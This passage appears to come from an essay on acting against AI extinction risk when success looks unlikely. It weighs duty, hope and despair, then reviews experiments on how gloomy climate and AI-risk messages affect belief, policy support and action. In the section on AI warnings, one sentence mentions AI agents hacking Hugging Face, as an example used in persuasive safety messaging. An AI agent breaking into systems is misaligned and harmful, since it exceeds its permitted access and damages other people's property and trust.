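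The main objection is that this appeal to duty gives too much weight to the person who tries and too little to those in danger. If the crew could rescue ten people from a nearer wreck, it would be wrong to row past them out of loyalty to a ship that has almost certainly sunk. The best reply is that a serious attempt includes caring about what works, so a crew that rows in the wrong direction to feel brave has not done its duty. But on this reply, what duty requires depends largely on results, so duty cannot replace expected value as a guide to choosing projects, though it works better as a reason to do something rather than nothing.

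People may also say that they cannot do what is asked of them. McKinnon answers with a definition from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed provided she tried and did not give up. By this definition, someone who cannot bring himself to be less selfish may still be able to be less selfish. Estlund imagines people queuing to ask whether this kind of weakness excuses them. Each is told that it does not, and no one would have a better excuse if all of humanity were in the queue.

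By the same definition, nobody in the research group is able to save humanity, because with a 5% chance of survival they would not tend to succeed however long they tried. So they can't have a duty to save it, but they can have a duty to do their share, since that is within their power.

**When failure is certain.** A person who knows that something is impossible can go through the motions, but she probably cannot still try to do it. McKinnon mentions someone in despair who keeps going because she promised a loved one, who has since died, that she would never give up. Such a promise can be a good reason to continue when success is very unlikely. But if she promised to look for a missing brother and has now found his body, more searching would not keep her promise. She might honor the spirit of the promise by burying him properly and looking after his children.

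When rescue is impossible, we still have duties to avoid adding to the harm, tell people the truth, and look after those who depend on us. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued in 1979 that a person may also have reason to protest against a wrong she can't prevent, in order to dissociate herself from it. An engineer could resign from a reckless AI company for that reason even if the company would quickly replace her. Protesting for this reason makes sense only for someone who would otherwise be taking part, so Hill's argument gives much less guidance to someone who has never worked on AI.

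Some people base the reason to act on character rather than obligation. According to BusinessGreen's *Why we all need Marvel's climate courage*, the climate scientist Kate Marvel thinks people facing a bleak outlook need courage, which lets them move beyond the tired argument between hope and despair. She has "infinite, gullible faith" in the goodness of individuals and none in the collective. Scranton's ethical pessimism similarly aims at acting well without expecting to win. Courage doesn't require good odds, but it does require a purpose. It may be brave to run into a burning house for a child who is probably dead, but not to run into one you know is empty.

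### Hope and optimism

Optimism is the belief that things will probably turn out well, so someone who accepts a 5% chance of survival can't be optimistic about it, but they can still hope. In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin imagines two cancer patients who join a drug trial with less than a 1% chance of being cured. Both want a cure and accept the figure, but one joined mainly to help future patients, while the slim chance of a cure keeps the other going. Hope must therefore be more than wanting something and thinking it possible. Martin argues that the hopeful patient also treats the chance as good enough to justify hopeful thoughts, feelings and plans.

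Some plans need a better chance of success than others to be worthwhile. If a seriously ill woman has a one in a hundred chance of living until next summer, that is good enough for imagining the summer, but not for spending her family's savings on a holiday then.

Hope is a reason to act only if the outcome is possible and worth wanting, and if hoping for it helps people act well, perhaps even making it more likely. McKinnon argues that both conditions hold in the case of climate change. In her account, to hope for a future outcome is to value it and to believe that it is compatible with logic and with the way the world works. People fall into despair when they come to think the outcome is impossible or extremely unlikely, and they often give up as a result. McKinnon replies that they can't be sure their own efforts make no difference, and that this uncertainty leaves room for hope.

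The reply succeeds against people who think their efforts are certain to be useless. It is less successful against people who think their efforts are very unlikely to help, because a person can be uncertain and still know that the odds are very poor. McKinnon also calls both states "despair", which would put Martin's hopeful patient in despair because she knows that a cure is extremely unlikely. It is clearer to call her a pessimist who hopes. Judgements of hopelessness can also be unreliable. McKinnon's paper opens with a forecast that Arctic summer sea ice could be gone as early as 2015, which proved as wrong as the one Bendell relied on.

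In nearly every real case, hope needs a probability above zero. A person who knows that an outcome cannot happen can wish for it or mourn it, but she can't hope for it. Strictly speaking, though, hope requires possibility rather than a probability above zero, because possible events sometimes have a probability of zero. Kosonen mentions an ideally sharp dart, which has zero probability of hitting any particular point on the board, though it will hit one of them.

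A more important exception is hope for something that nobody can yet describe or assign a probability. Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) discusses this kind of hope through the life of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow people of the American plains. Crow life had revolved around hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. Once the buffalo had gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation, Plenty Coups said, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes him to mean that the actions that had made up a good life no longer made sense. A warrior could not show courage by planting a stick to mark territory when there was no longer any territory to defend.

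As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree but one. That tree was the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream as advice to learn from the white settlers. As a leader, he followed that advice, encouraging education and negotiating to keep part of his people's land. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, because he trusted that something good would come although he did not yet have the concepts to say what it would be.

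Radical hope fits the collapse of a society well, because people who lose one way of life may later find another that they could not have imagined. Extinction leaves nobody to find one, so radical hope fits it badly. Someone who expects extinction could still have radical hope about a successor with values we don't understand, but she should be wary of it, because if she can't say what would make the successor's life good, she also can't say what would count as a disappointment.

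In *Mobilizing Hope* (2022), Darrel Moellendorf asks for more than the mere possibility of success. He looks for "hope-makers", facts that give people some evidence that success is within reach, such as cheaper renewable energy or a growing protest movement. International agreements can also be hope-makers, but not all are strong. Lenzi points out in his review of the book, *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future*, that the Paris Agreement legally requires countries only to submit pledges and report on their progress. Campaigners can use Moellendorf's standard to ask which facts support their hope and whether those facts are still true.

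McKinnon's argument that hope makes success more likely relies on the example of a climber at the edge of a crevasse. If the climber believes she can jump it, she is more likely to make it. But confidence helps her only after she has decided to jump. If it raises her chance from 10% to 20%, she should still look for another way round. Confidence also helps only where performance depends on it. A government may sign a treaty because it expects others to sign, so confidence can help a treaty campaign, but it can't make a faulty method of aligning AI work.

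Hope becomes self-deception when wanting an outcome raises a person's estimate of its probability. Martin's hopeful patient puts her chance at 1% and believes that figure. If she still said 1% but made plans that were sensible only at 50%, or stopped reading her test results, she would be deceiving herself. A campaigner can check for this by writing down what news would lower her estimate and, if that news comes, seeing whether her estimate falls.

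According to *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, most philosophers think despair is not a rational response to climate change. But Menges and Altehenger argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that it is valuable, partly because it is an especially fitting way to recognise how severe the damage is. That seems right about damage that nobody can now undo. A person who despairs of saving a particular glacier can still hope to limit warming.

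### Survival, a good ending, and when to stop

Expected value increasingly favours work on failure as the odds of survival worsen, as the earlier comparison of projects showed. Failure work also avoids most of the trouble with tiny probabilities. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, the situation a fail-safe measure is meant for is 99.9% likely to arise, though the measure may not work. The exception is a measure against a very rare kind of failure. If one failure in a million would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, work to prevent it also has only a tiny chance of making a difference. To decide whether to do that work, someone would need a limit on how bad the future can be, rather than on how good it can be, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit.

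The argument from joint effort applies mainly to survival, because a treaty needs many governments and campaigners, whereas one person can comfort a dying neighbour alone. Duty supports both aims. A mother can owe her children a serious attempt to keep them alive and also a happy childhood in case the attempt fails. If the chance of survival were 5%, she might reasonably miss some bedtimes to campaign, but she could not justify missing them if it were one in ten billion. Hope can shift from survival to a good ending. A person who stops hoping that humanity will survive can hope that people will be kind to one another at the end, just as dying patients often stop hoping for a cure and start hoping to see a grandchild.

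People can stop without being certain of failure if another use of the same effort would do more good, after allowing for doubt, and if stopping doesn't break a promise or abandon people who rely on them. The campaigner who gives the hopeful case a 10% chance might think that treaty talks have a 50% chance of starting within two years in that case and a 5% chance in the grim one. If no talks start, she should lower the hopeful case to 5.5%, and the expected gain from doubling the odds falls from 1.7 points to 1.0. After two more years without talks, it falls to 0.6. If a project to make failure less bad would gain 0.8 points, she should stay with the campaign after the first disappointment and change projects after the second.

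She should settle on a test like this in advance, because someone who has given years to a cause can explain away almost any bad news. Exhaustion is a good reason to rest or stop, but it is not evidence about the odds of success. Anyone who leaves a joint effort should tell the others in time for them to replace her, because a campaign that needs 10,000 people and has exactly 10,000 will fail if one of them quietly stops turning up.

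## What experiments show about bleak messages

A campaigner who expects to fail also has to decide what to tell other people. If she says humanity has a 5% chance of survival, some listeners may join her, some may give up, and others may spend more time with their children. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt feared predictions of collapse would weaken the climate movement, while Yudkowsky thought years of reassurance would leave the public unready for a real chance to survive.

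Experiments can help settle this, but the answer depends on what researchers measure. A person can believe a danger is serious but oppose a tax to reduce it, support the tax without ever mentioning it, or post about the danger every day without spending any time helping. It is therefore best to distinguish four responses: belief, stated support for policies, willingness to share information, and action that takes money, time or effort.

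### Four responses to one gloomy message

The largest experiment comes from climate research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one message at random or, in the control group, read a passage from a novel. One message used "doom and gloom" information about the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad. Participants then rated their climate beliefs and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted, one for each page of numbers they searched for certain combinations.

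| Response | Average | Effect of the gloomy message | Best result from any message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 85.7 out of 100 | None | 2.3% higher, after presenting the threat as close to home |
| Support for policies | 72.2 out of 100 | None overall | 2.6% higher, after writing a letter for a child to read in the future |
| Willingness to share | 56.9% | 12.1% higher | The gloomy message |
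| Trees planted | 5.2 out of 8 | Lower | No message beat the control |

The researchers reported in Scientific American that the gloomy message had no overall effect on belief in climate change or support for climate policies. But among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change, it reduced support for those policies.

Participants said whether they would share a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, not the gloomy message itself. The result on sharing therefore shows that frightened people were keener to pass on practical information, but it is weak evidence of how far frightening messages spread.

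Tree planting may have dropped because people ran short of time. The messages that reduced it also took the longest to complete, so people who had set aside a fixed time for the survey had less of it left for trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that planting a few trees may seem futile to someone who has just read how vast the problem is.

A follow-up removed the difference in time. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave 3,055 participants from six of the countries a second task. They could rest for ten seconds and earn a little for charity, or spend the same ten seconds clicking boxes and earn more. Half the choices benefited a climate charity and half a charity that feeds hungry people. The control group worked more readily for the food charity,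 but people who had received the gloomy message had no such preference. Relative to the food charity, they chose to work for the climate charity about 3 percentage points more often.

That is weak evidence that gloom motivates people. The gloomy message had no consistent effect on a second measure, an estimate of how much the required effort put each person off. Cutler and colleagues also tested each of the 11 messages at the usual 5% threshold, so 11 messages with no effect would produce about one false positive for every two such experiments. Still, the result makes it less likely that gloom caused the drop in tree planting by making people give up.

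Smaller experiments have mostly found that alarming messages have little effect. According to *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, doom-and-gloom arguments did not persuade more people than neutral information to take part in a picture-sorting task, and when the researchers combined all their studies, the doom-and-gloom arguments persuaded slightly fewer. *The limits of alarm* reports two experiments in Spain, with 3,000 people in 2024 and 4,000 in 2025. Reading about possible future climates did not change participants' support for publicly funded climate measures or their willingness to pay.

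Other kinds of message also often fail to change actions that take money or effort. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarises an experiment with 13,000 Americans in which the best messages, such as those stressing that scientists agree, changed beliefs but not donations. A campaigner who replaces a gloomy leaflet with a cheerful one should therefore not expect many more volunteers.

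### Fear and the belief that one can help

Health researchers have studied frightening messages, or "fear appeals", for decades. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes the most widely used theory, in which a frightened person can either control the danger by doing what the message recommends or control the fear by resisting the message. People are more likely to act if they think that the recommended step works and that they can take it.

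In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people what they could do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics say such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases.

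There is much less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. For road safety, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* attributes the inconsistent results of earlier experiments partly to differences in how researchers measured driving.

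Fear appeals are also hard to use for existential risk. A vaccination takes an hour and protects the person who gets it. Someone who campaigns for an AI treaty may give up years for a 1 in 2,100 chance of making the difference, and nobody can honestly tell her that the recommended action works.

Hopeful messages have been no more powerful. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included taking action, intending to act, supporting policies and looking for information. People who felt hopeful about what they themselves could do were considerably more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those who felt hopeful because they thought climate change was not a problem were less engaged, to the same degree.

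Geiger and colleagues found that messages designed to create hope raised engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to the 53rd percentile. Messages about what society could achieve had an effect of 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. Messages about what the reader could achieve had an effect of 0.18, but only two studies had tested them. After they excluded one unusual result, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most. Perhaps being active makes people hopeful, or perhaps a sense of being able to help produces both.

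These findings give little support to the worry that hope makes people complacent, unless the hope comes from denying the danger. They give equally little support to the view that campaigners must hide bad news to keep people involved.

### Being told that it is too late

Unlike a frightening forecast, a message that nothing will help implies that action is pointless. *I have no future*, a 2025 commentary, argues that believing it is too late to address climate change produces despair that undermines action. That is plausible, but few experiments have tested it directly.

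In an experiment with a representative sample of 1,760 Americans, some participants read a fatalistic passage before a description of the 2022 US climate law. The passage warned that climate change might soon outpace our ability to adapt and that we were in a mass extinction. Reading it reduced support for the law among political independents. The passage did not say that the law would fail or that it was too late to act, so even this experiment tested something milder than true fatalism.

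*Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (2017), by Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum, is a better test of helplessness. People who read that their own actions made no meaningful difference had weaker intentions to save energy. In another experiment, people given such a message reported using more energy a week later. This is some of the best evidence that a discouraging message can change what people do, though energy use was self-reported. However, the message was about one person's power, and someone can believe that she makes no difference and still expect humanity to succeed.

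Bleak messages can also make people distrust the messenger. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed with ordinary and extreme climate headlines. On a seven-point scale of manipulativeness, the control group rated the ordinary headlines 3.3 on average and the extreme ones 4.4. For each extra point people gave the extreme headlines, their intention to cut their own emissions was 0.13 points weaker on a five-point scale.

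O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that doom messages may undermine people's intentions. But every participant saw the extreme headlines, so the experiment could not compare them with people who had not. People who dislike climate policies may find such headlines manipulative and also have no plans to fly less.

Another part of the experiment counts against the idea that seeing headlines as manipulative weakens intentions. Before seeing the feed, half the participants watched a video about emotional manipulation in headlines, with examples from climate news. They rated the extreme headlines almost a point more manipulative than the control group did. If that perception weakened intentions, theirs should have been about 0.12 lower than the control group's. They were 0.04 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The video did reduce sharing of extreme headlines, from an average of 0.32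 per person in the control group to 0.18 among those who watched it.

### Warnings about AI

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract the public from harms that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

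The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, indistinguishable from no change. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

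That is good evidence against distraction in people's stated views about risks, but it doesn't show how newspapers or governments divide their attention. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article reports only the ratings of AI's effects.

In other experiments, researchers asked people about policy. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 American participants. Three groups read a frightening, hopeful or mixed version of an article about catastrophic AI risk, and a control group read no article.

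| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is high | Highest after the frightening article. The share giving the top rating was 9%, against 2% in the control group |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the frightening article |
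| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Slightly higher after the frightening and the hopeful articles |

Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better, which may explain why that article did as well as the frightening one in winning support for regulation. The frightening article did better in winning support for a pause, which is a more drastic remedy. But each tone had only one article, so some other feature could explain the differences. Johanna also advises caution because the project tested too many things without firm predictions.

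*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Of the six themes tested, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. The researchers, some of whom work for an organisation that campaigns on AI, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

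But the method makes people rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The ranking therefore can't show that extinction warnings put anyone off. Trippenbach and colleagues also measured what people thought would persuade them, which can differ from what actually persuades them.

Campaigners may not have to choose between the two kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI. The most persuasive case for safety rules began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and then to future catastrophes. This approach is promising, but focus groups are small and have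 no control group, so it needs to be tested in an experiment before we can draw conclusions about the public.

Longer exposure to the argument can change people's stated probabilities. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI development went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

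Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience members had chosen to attend, the comparison leaves out about half of them, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not ask whether anyone later took any action.

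*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar short-term change among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who became more concerned after reading any of several stories about AI harms. So warnings about AI raise concern and can raise support for regulation, but it is still unknown whether they lead people to take action that requires sacrifice.

### People who already work on the danger

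Members of the public can forget a bleak headline by the evening, but people who work on AI risk hear such forecasts from colleagues for years, and some may have chosen the work because of them. There seems to be no published survey of how their leaders' pessimism affects what they do, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

Replies to Yudkowsky's 2022 "Death with Dignity" post varied. One reader wrote that the post, together with a technical report, had persuaded them that nobody knew what to do, so they had decided to try to solve alignment. Another had the same experience and resolved to change the direction of their life. A third did not expect the post to make them happier or more productive, and others thought it would demoralise people. In the discussion of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation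 because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. Ladish did not know how large the effect was.

These replies show that people can respond in opposite ways, but not how many respond in each way, because readers who have just found a purpose are probably more likely to comment than those who quietly give up. The replies also don't show whether the newly determined readers were still working on alignment a year later. Some people never consider the argument at all. One reader's brother, for example, had decided not to worry about AI because he thought Yudkowsky was an alarmist with a cultish following.

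Climate activists offer a partial comparison. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* followed young activists and volunteers, who began with more distress about the climate than other young people. After six months, action was associated with more hope, greater wellbeing and closer ties to others, but distress about the climate had also risen. A person can evidently become more upset about a danger and more attached to the work of preventing it. However, the participants did not receive a bleak message, and those who were coping well may have found it easier to stay active.

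### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tracks what people do in the months after hearing that success is unlikely but possible. Most measure the response to one message within minutes, among people with no special connection to the problem. In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) have registered an American experiment, which should end in January 2027, on beliefs about society's long-term path. It will add evidence about the public but can't settle how researchers or activists respond.

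In a direct test, all participants would get the same account of AI risk except for the stated chance of survival, perhaps 5%, 50% or 95%. Half of each group would also learn about something useful they could do. The experimenters would then need to record donations, volunteering and job changes over the following year. They could also compare support for quick and slow remedies, to test the economic model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient.

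The experimenters would also have to ask what people did instead. Someone who stops campaigning to care for a dying parent has changed priorities, but in a count of campaign hours she looks the same as someone who gave up. The same count would miss a researcher who moves from alignment to making AI failures less bad. Without that information, nobody can say whether bleak forecasts push people towards despair or towards a different kind of good ending.

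Averages could also hide the responses that matter most. A warning that leads one listener in a thousand to spend a career on AI safety hardly changes the average response, but it may do more good than one that slightly raises everyone's concern. Losing one experienced researcher could do as much harm. To detect a rise from one new recruit per thousand people to two, an experiment would need more than 23,000 people in each group and would have to follow them long enough to see who stayed.
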